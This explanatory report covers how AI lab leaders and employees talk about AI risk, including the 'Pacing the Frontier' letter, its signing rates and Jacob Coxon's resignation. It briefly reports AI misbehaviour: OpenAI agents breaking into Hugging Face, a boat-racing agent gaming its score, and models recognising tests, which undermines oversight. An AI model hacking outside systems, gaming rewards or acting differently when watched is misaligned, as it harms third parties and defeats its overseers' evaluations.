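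In September 2026, the blogger Manton Reece reposted Altman's reply to Amodei's essay. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He added that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Chief executives rarely confirm that their companies are debating this issue, though Altman didn't say who had argued for what.

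Altman may have been quieter in those years because he was less worried, as OpenAI's early models were useful and fairly easy to control. He was also raising very large sums of money, and talk of extinction might have put investors off. Or he may have decided that the public had heard enough about it. We can't tell from his essays which of these reasons mattered most, but the timing is suggestive. He wrote most starkly before he ran a lab, and returned to the subject after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company.

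### The disagreement about jobs

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree more openly about job losses than about extinction. Altman and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly disagreed about job losses in May 2026, and Altman's essays also differ from Amodei's on the subject.

Altman accepted in *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He expected society to become rich enough to try policies it could never afford before, and he expected people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs.

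Amodei thinks AI is likely to affect jobs differently from earlier technology. In January he predicted that it would disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so workers could move to others, but he expects AI to improve at almost all mental work at once and too quickly for people to adapt.

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it should still be worthwhile for people to do the work where their disadvantage is smallest, because this frees the AI for more valuable tasks. Amodei replied that the principle breaks down when AI is thousands of times more productive. An AI that is 1,000 times as fast as a person can do an hour of that person's work in 3.6 seconds. If explaining the task and checking the result would take longer than that,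 the AI saves time by doing the work itself.

In June, Amodei denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he gave these warnings so that governments and companies could prepare. He suggested insuring workers against a fall in wages, rewarding employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses proved permanent, paying people a basic income.

The two chief executives agree that AI will eliminate many jobs but disagree about how readily new ones will replace them. Readers can infer little from these views about how likely either executive thinks extinction is, because someone could expect full employment until a catastrophe, or mass unemployment in an otherwise safe world.

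### Other leaders

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, made fear the main theme of *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech from October 2025. He recalled that, as a child, he saw frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

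Clark's main example came from his time at OpenAI, where researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark saw the same problem in modern systems, which were becoming capable enough to help design their successors. He called himself an optimist because he expected the technology to keep improving, and he was afraid for the same reason. He wanted labs to listen to the public's worries and share more information, but did not suggest that Anthropic should stop developing AI. A White House adviser accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation.

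Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has explained his views mostly in interviews. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. In August 2025 he told the same newspaper that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and produce more scientific tools, and perhaps even a cure for cancer. He has declined to put a number on the risk because he thinks nobody can estimate it that precisely, though he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was definitely not zero.

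His co-founder Shane Legg was less reluctant to give numbers. In 2011, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level. Legg answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of engineered diseases. Even the bottom of his range is as high as the median in most of the AI Impacts surveys, although he was asked about a much shorter period.

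Meta's leaders have played down the danger. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" in general terms, but wrote mostly about giving everyone an assistant that helps them reach their own goals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had gone further in October 2024, when he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that researchers should learn to build something as clever as a house cat before worrying about how to control superintelligence.

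Staff don't necessarily share their leaders' views, so Zuckerberg's letter alone isn't enough to judge opinion at Meta. Several Meta employees signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI.

### How the essays are built

Amodei begins both of his pacing essays with the benefits. In the first paragraph of the September essay, he mentions cures for most major diseases, rapid economic growth and a renaissance of democracy, along with his father's death and his own early-stage cancer. He turns to the risks in the second paragraph. In the third, he presents not building AI at all and building it too fast as two bad options, and describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between them. He thus presents continuing to build as the moderate choice before he proposes a plan.

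Putting the cures before the botnet affects which questions come to mind, though it doesn't make Amodei's arguments any better or worse. Someone who has just read about cures is likely to ask how people can get them safely. If the essay began with the botnet, the same reader might ask who gave a company permission to take such risks. Investors and officials can also see from the opening that Amodei isn't an enemy of technology, which may make them more willing to consider the rest.

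Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei starts with the benefits. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, so Amodei, as its chief executive, has to believe that it can, or at least say so.

Pachocki used the opposite order. He began with the night in 2023 when he and a colleague realised that they would see machines smarter than themselves, and left the benefits until near the end because he considered the dangers more urgent. Mowshowitz called this essay "an excellent warning". Yet Pachocki and Amodei both conclude that their companies should keep building, but slow down if others do too, and that governments should set the rules. Readers can therefore infer little about a company's policy from whether its leader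 discusses benefits or risks first.

In their essays, Amodei and Pachocki present their warnings as personal views and their commitments as company positions. Amodei writes "I" when he describes the danger and "Anthropic" when he makes a commitment, such as admitting outside evaluators. Pachocki writes "I believe" before his claim that no lab has solved alignment, but he writes that "OpenAI" will hold back further scaling "as needed". Reporting that "OpenAI says no lab has solved alignment" would therefore attribute Pachocki's personal opinion to the company.

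### What the essays leave out

Amodei rarely puts a number on the danger in his essays. In January he thought "our odds are good" if people acted carefully, and in November he thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". He has been more specific in conversation. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

In November, Amodei gave a reason for avoiding such numbers. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. They do, but an estimate can take those choices into account. He could say, for instance, that he expects a 20% risk if the race continues and 5% if governments adopt his plan. The AI Futures Project published estimates in this form. Such estimates would help readers judge whether his proposals are large enough for the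 danger he describes.

The conditions for stopping are just as vague. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it or who would decide. Pachocki's "as needed" leaves the same questions open. Outsiders could check a more specific commitment, such as not training a larger model if independent evaluators can't show by a certain date that they would detect a model that was deceiving them. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, wanted companies to write down an exit strategy of this sort in advance.

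Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the critic Harlan Stewart's complaint that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said that it should act as if the situation might be very dangerous until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In January 2026 Amodei said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of danger. The subjects differ slightly, since the first statement was about Anthropic's own behavior and the second was mainly about what governments should force everyone to do. But a company that expects warning signs to be "sudden and hard to spot", as Anthropic put it in 2023, takes a serious risk if it waits for clear ones.

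The essays also reveal little about disagreement among staff. Amodei wrote in September that he, his co-founders and his employees had "grappled with" the balance of benefit and risk since Anthropic began. In January he thanked many staff for commenting on his draft, but he didn't say what any of them had objected to. His claim that the right choices could make the risks very small doesn't show how differently a senior colleague sees the matter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

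Amodei recognises a version of this problem. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and gave this as a reason to let in outside evaluators. Ball (2026) singles out the line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Outside evaluators may improve the company's reports, but they won't choose what Amodei includes in his essays.

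### The argument over tone

Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism of Amodei's January essay is that it uses the phrase "autonomy risks" for what Mowshowitz would call AI takeover or everyone dying. He argues that with this wording, readers who would prefer not to think about extinction can easily miss the point. He also objects that Amodei dismissed more worried people as quasi-religious without naming them or answering their best arguments.

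One example is the claim that pessimists imagine an AI obsessed with a single goal. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who says that the number of goals makes no difference. Yudkowsky used examples with one goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because they are easier to explain. An AI with a hundred goals would have as much use for power as one with a single goal. Amodei's finding that models have complicated personalities doesn't refute this. His argument also requires that models with humanlike personalities pursue their aims less relentlessly, which is plausible for current systems but much less certain for more powerful ones.

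Amodei defends a measured tone partly on political grounds. He thinks that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people dominated the discussion, often on social media, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He says this led to a backlash in which AI risk became a partisan issue and politicians turned to AI's opportunities instead. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated campaign by people with money and power at stake, and thinks different vocabulary would not have prevented that campaign.

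Amodei's other reasons don't depend on who caused the backlash. He admits that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the dangers may never appear. Regulation can also backfire, and it restricts people who doubt the risks and may be right. When alarming predictions fail, the next warning can be harder to believe. In January Amodei thought that AI as capable as his imagined country of geniuses could be one or two years away, while Mowshowitz gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Because Amodei wrote "could" instead of "will", he would lose less credibility if Mowshowitz is right.

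Even Mowshowitz thought the essay would work for its likely audience, people who knew the basics and would listen to Amodei because of his position. He also preferred its urgency to Altman's writing, which he said was about "cool ideas and raising revenue".

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow down, and his main rivals agreed within hours. He may have been too worried in January about how people would react to a direct appeal. But the essay was only a partial test of plainer language, because the attack on Hugging Face had frightened much of the industry by September. The same words might have achieved far less eight months earlier.

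## Joint letters by lab employees

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, Dario Amodei and more than a thousand other lab employees asked the US government to help make an AI slowdown possible. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and about six weeks before Amodei wrote that AI companies had to slow down. Because a joint letter shows how many people will sign the same words, it is better evidence than a leader's essay of how widely people share a concern, but worse evidence of what any one of them believes.

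### The text and its single request

The signers say that AI could greatly improve the future but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which brings "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no good way to slow all frontier development at once. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

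They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and they didn't define the tools. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the letter the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He agreed with Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, that the letter has no plan for intervening and no evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers. Fist would start by improving the government's ability to monitor frontier AI and enforcing chip export controls more strictly.

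Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, report that anyone can exactly reproduce the numbers a model computes internally if the lab records enough about how it ran the model. An inspector could use this to rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and check that the results match, which would make it harder for the lab to pass off a secret training run as ordinary service to customers.

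Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Encode's general counsel had received OpenAI's subpoena at dinner time the year before. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that everyone on the first-day list had passed an identity check, though it is unclear how the check worked. At least one pseudonymous signer, an OpenAI employee known online as roon, gave the organisers a real name. Roon said they had chosen to display the pseudonym because it was "cooler".

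### Who signed

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 came from smaller labs, such as Thinking Machines, and from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

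The total reached 1,293 on the morning of 30 July and 1,324 by 2 August, the figure that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed within a day of the letter's publication. They probably didn't all decide to sign that day, because the letter was already circulating when Bloomberg broke the story, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

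The best-known signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, as well as OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, joined them within two days. Amodei also signed. Sam Altman supported the idea in public but was not among the leading names.

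### What the signing rates can show

On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced the results, which are in the first three columns of figures below. The last two columns are hypothetical.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Support among staff, if a fifth of supporters signed | Supporters who signed, if half the staff support the request |
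|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 49% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 17% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 10% | 4% |

These rates are rough. Trask searched the page for each company's name, so the count for Google DeepMind includes people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. If the headcount covers only Google DeepMind, the lab's true rate was below 1.9%. LinkedIn numbers depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Anthropic reportedly had about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, so it probably had fewer than 5,567 in July. With 4,500 employees, its rate would have been 12%.

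Later signatures can't have changed the result much. Even if all 190 people who signed after the first-day count had worked at Anthropic, its signing rate would have been only 13%.

Some employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or had no opinion about it. Others may have agreed but worried about their careers, disliked signing petitions, or never received an invitation. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore only a minimum estimate of support, and true support could be several times higher. Even this minimum may be slightly too high, because the chief executive and several co-founders signed, and a few employees may have signed to fit in.

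The headcounts also include many people the organisers may not have tried to reach. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known employees signed. If, for example, 2,000 of Anthropic's employees did technical work and 450 of its signers were among them, the rate among technical staff would be 22.5%, more than twice the company-wide figure.

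The signing rates don't establish that Anthropic's staff were three times as worried as OpenAI's, because they fit both hypothetical columns. In one, a fifth of supporters signed at each company, so support differed by a factor of three. In the other, half the staff at every company supported the request, but Anthropic's supporters were three times as willing to sign as OpenAI's. Both explanations are probably partly right, since Anthropic attracts people who are worried about AI, and its supporters had good reason to be more willing to sign because their chief executive had signed.

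### How the wording brought people together

In a hypothetical lab with 100 employees, 10 would sign a call for a ban on further development, 25 would sign a call to slow down now, and 60 would sign a request to prepare for a possible slowdown. Each larger group includes the smaller ones. An organiser who wants the longest list will choose the mildest request and get 60 names, but readers won't be able to tell whether 10 of the signers want a ban or none do.

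Mowshowitz thinks *Pacing the Frontier* handled this trade-off about as well as possible. It separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign even if they doubted that the time had come to act, or disagreed about the size of the danger.

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and found it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He considered the opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed" a very mild description of the danger. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and a joint statement about better commutes would look bad. Mowshowitz thought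 the "not guaranteed" sentence played down the danger more than any other in the letter, and was sad that it wasn't stronger.

They disagreed about most of the rest:

- **"To realize AI's potential".** Soares thought this treated AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when its potential includes killing everyone. Mowshowitz found the criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".
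- **"Address emerging risks".** Soares suspected that the public would think of models hacking companies, while some signers meant machines displacing humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so.
- **Security measures and oversight.** Soares considered these useless against a superintelligence that is improving itself. Mowshowitz thought they would help a little, and that people could agree they were necessary before arguing about whether they were enough.
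- **"Building on work already underway".** Soares read this as an attempt to pretend that somebody had the problem under control. Mowshowitz took it as a pitch to the White House, which had recently begun monitoring new models.

Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. He pointed out that "may" already keeps a signer from claiming too much. Mowshowitz liked this version better than the original, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

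Soares wanted lab staff to give the public an honest warning, and the text is evasive by that standard. It did succeed in building the broad coalition for one useful step that Mowshowitz wanted. On either reading, the text is limited evidence of what lab employees believe. A signature shows that someone thinks the world should be able to slow AI down, but neither a signature nor its absence shows whether they fear extinction.

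### What the signers wrote for themselves

The signatories' optional comments reveal more than their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which is when AI's ability to build better AI reaches a runaway stage. He believes humanity's survival depends on everyone agreeing to slow down.

Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown soon, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder.

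Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Vie McCoy, signed the same text and wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". McCoy looks forward to many superintelligences living alongside people and saw the letter as a way to avoid unlikely disasters along the way. McCoy also promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said that society might never need it. She signed because she thought nobody could invent a safe way to do it in the middle of a crisis.

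Carroll and McCoy would probably vote differently on almost any actual slowdown. They agree only that governments should be able to impose one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". That fits McCoy, Moore and Song, but Clyde's comment shows it isn't true of every signer.

Some signers cared as much about the list of signatures as about the request. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wanted a slowdown and hoped that people at different labs, and in China, would see that the others wanted one too. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an OpenAI co-founder, likewise hoped to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This matters if only a lack of trust stops the labs from slowing down together. A letter can make trust more likely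 by showing that staff at rival labs would like to slow down, though it can't prove what their companies will do.

The most common suspicion about such letters is that the signers have hidden motives. O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement. He believes that every signer he knows is sincere, and he suspects that some critics look for ulterior motives because they would find it disturbing if people in the industry really believed the situation was this serious. His account is decent evidence about the signers he knows, but he can't vouch for the executives on the list or for most of the other thousand signers.

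### People who didn't sign

Lab employees who have publicly explained a decision not to sign are hard to find. Most people who decline to sign a petition never mention it, and an employee would gain little by criticising a letter their boss supported. The public record therefore names the supporters but almost none of the opponents inside the labs.

The most reluctant signers offer the best clue to what the opponents may think, since colleagues with slightly stronger doubts could easily have decided not to sign. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described a "conflicted endorsement". He opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and is wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised OpenAI's subpoenas the previous autumn, wasn't sure automated research was the right focus for the government, and hoped the new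 tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

Critics outside the labs raised objections that some insiders presumably share. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the labs' leaders "could just stop". The signers already address Sinofsky's point in the letter, where they say that a company that slowed down alone would lose too much to its competitors. That answer is more convincing from a junior engineer than from a chief executive, who can at least decide how fast one lab moves.

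### Whether the letter was dissent

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their support within hours. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI was more careful and wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

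The day after the letter came out, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. Soares had already guessed that the companies' communications teams fought over the wording. Altman didn't say which phrases OpenAI had changed. Employees may have softened the text to win the company's support, or they may have pushed the company to take a position it would otherwise have avoided. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the drafts.

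If dissent means publicly opposing one's employer, whether the signers were dissenting depends on where they worked. Anthropic's signers agreed with their chief executive, and OpenAI's agreed with a position their company adopted the same day. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had recently proposed an international standards body for new AI models, so its signers weren't clearly opposing their employer either.

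Meta is the most likely case of real disagreement. On the day of the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that other labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling the technology would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web reported. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, still signed the letter, and wrote that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress. But the two men didn't directly contradict each other, because Zuckerberg was mainly attacking the idea that a few companies or governments should control superintelligence, and someone could want AI to be widely available and also to arrive more slowly.

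Companies can support several causes at once if none requires much sacrifice. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Governments would find it much harder to slow down the users of such models once companies have released them. OpenAI tried to combine the two positions by offering to develop pacing tools with the open-source community.

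An employer's support also makes a signature less informative, because signing is less risky. Still, almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names. Many had probably signed before they knew what their employers would do, and some may have wanted to avoid attention online. But some may have thought signing could harm their careers.

Dissent is easier to find in the comments than in the letter. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," which Scholz said make catastrophe much more likely. Of the 70 people who commented on the first day, only Scholz directly blamed their own employer. Carroll also went well beyond OpenAI's official statement by suggesting a possible ban. The rest mostly blamed competition, a problem they share with their managers and that neither group can solve alone.

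The signers' call for an international effort put leading US AI companies and their staff at odds with the Trump administration, which had argued that international rules for AI would handicap the country against China. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the call would work, comparing it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little influence even though physicists had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they lack expertise and that a credible public statement gives them cover to act.

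Some politicians outside the White House did take up the idea. In early September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI adopted the phrase "pace the frontier" and called on the labs to agree on a framework themselves (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Schulman had made much the same request in July, writing that labs should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. By returning the request to the companies, the legislators made it harder for them to support pacing while waiting for somebody else to begin.

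### Comparison with other letters

| Letter | Who signed | Who was supposed to act | What the signers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Researchers, lab leaders and public figures | Nobody in particular | More priority for the risk of extinction |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | About 700 of 770 employees | OpenAI's board | Altman's return and the board's resignation |
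| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Their own executives | A refusal of the Pentagon's terms |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,324 lab employees by 2 August | The US government | Tools for slowing AI if necessary |

The 2023 extinction statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't say what anyone should do about it. *Pacing the Frontier*, in 2026, made a specific request but didn't mention extinction. Each group of organisers left out one of the two subjects on which their signers were most likely to disagree.

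The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the statement was meant to help people voice concern about the most severe risks and show them how many others shared it. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signers, according to TechYes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. They confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Reports on the 2026 letter give less detail about how its signers' identities were checked.

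Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement. Sullivan reported in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that critics questioned whether they were acting in good faith. A comparison in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* suggests that leaders were willing to name the danger but avoided calling for restrictions. Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign the March 2023 call for a six-month pause, and as of October 2025 none had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about slowing down, but it is only a partial exception because it requests just the means to slow down.

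The letter with the highest signing rate was about OpenAI's leadership, not AI risk. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow him to Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. That is 91%, compared with 3.3% for *Pacing the Frontier* at the same company. The later letter drew half as many OpenAI signatures, but the company was almost 14 times as large by then.

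OpenAI's staff signed the two letters in very different circumstances, so the 28-fold difference between them doesn't measure how much they cared about Altman relative to the pace of AI. In 2023 they faced an emergency at their own company. They had jobs waiting for them at Microsoft, and a planned sale of employees' shares depended on OpenAI surviving. Once nine out of ten colleagues had signed, the rest were also under pressure because a missing name would stand out. None of this applied in July 2026. Still, the 2023 letter shows that OpenAI's staff could organise almost everyone within days when they wanted to.

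They also had power over the people they addressed, since a company without employees is worth very little. Altman returned within days. One of Mowshowitz's readers concluded that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had the same power, because their companies can't train new models without them, but they didn't threaten to use it.

*We Will Not Be Divided* was closer to ordinary dissent. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had rejected. Employees of both companies urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Nearly a thousand people signed, according to TechRadar's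 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They kept up the pressure even after the Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

These employees faced another prisoner's dilemma. Each company might have preferred that both refuse, but feared losing the contract if its rival gave in. The signers argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and a public list of names helped remove that uncertainty. The July letter's organisers used similar reasoning. But in February the signers wanted their own executives to turn down a customer, while in July they wanted the government to help everyone at once. The February request was therefore harder for the companies to grant and riskier for the signers.

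Employees elsewhere have criticised their companies more bluntly. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They were a tiny share of Amazon's workforce of more than a million. Their letter clearly differed from the company's position, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was much closer to the positions of its signers' employers.

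Neel Nanda's two signatures show how much easier it had become to speak about AI risk. In June 2024 he was the only current lab employee to sign *A Right to Warn* by name, at a time when Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* predicted that such appeals would achieve nothing. Two years later, he was one of 867 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name on its first day. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic also signed by name that day, but by mid-September he had decided that signing wasn't enough.

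## Resignations and the replies of colleagues who stayed

Resigning in protest can be stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, because the person gives up a salary and often a good deal of stock, but it is evidence about only that person. The most widely read resignation announcement so far is Jacob Coxon's. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. On the evening of 8 September 2026, six weeks after signing *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon, then 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic.

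### Coxon's case against both companies

Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't expect anyone else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This is the usual argument for joining a careful lab, but he no longer found it good enough.

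Coxon also wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him in private that they are afraid. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces the post. His claim about AI's builders doesn't fit easily with his description of OpenAI, whose staff also build AI. Perhaps he meant that OpenAI's staff would agree the risk exists but don't let it affect their work, which would match Leo Gao's impression of colleagues there. The report of private fear is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it because Coxon named nobody.

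In interviews he was milder about Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED the company was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and that he didn't think it was cutting corners on safety. He told CNN that today's AI doesn't yet threaten civilisation. He left mainly because of what he expected to happen. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said that a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He said oversight is also getting harder because models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them.

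He did not reveal any lawbreaking or hidden incident, though Axios called him a whistleblower. California's AI law would probably not have protected him, because he went public.

A week after resigning, he was harsher about Anthropic. According to Slashdot, he wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race towards self-improving AI, and that OpenAI dropped projects such as Sora, its video generator, because Anthropic "was going for the jugular". Both of his judgements could be true, since a company can take more care than its rivals over each model and still have started a race that makes all of them less careful.

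Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. The argument that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is much weaker if they can, but if they can't, his departure mostly leaves a leading lab with one fewer worried employee. He suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, and wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

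Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a news report that he started only in July, but four months fits Coxon's statement that he left two months before he would have begun to receive shares, at the six-month mark. Either way, he had spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI. He also worked on pretraining, not alignment. He was well placed to see how fast models were improving, but less well placed to predict how Anthropic's leaders would behave under pressure.

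Paddo writes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post went up, and that three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics saw this as coordinated. Coxon clearly planned for publicity, as people leaving with a message usually do, but that doesn't affect whether he was right.

### What his colleagues confirmed

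The day after the thread, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same exchange, he gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The Next Web stresses that the 10% is Hubinger's own estimate, not a company forecast. His estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which most readers took to mean 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger presumably expects the danger to change as models improve, so his figure for 2030 could be lower or higher. Coxon later gave a different timeframe, telling an online audience that a malevolent AI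 could appear "in the 2030s".

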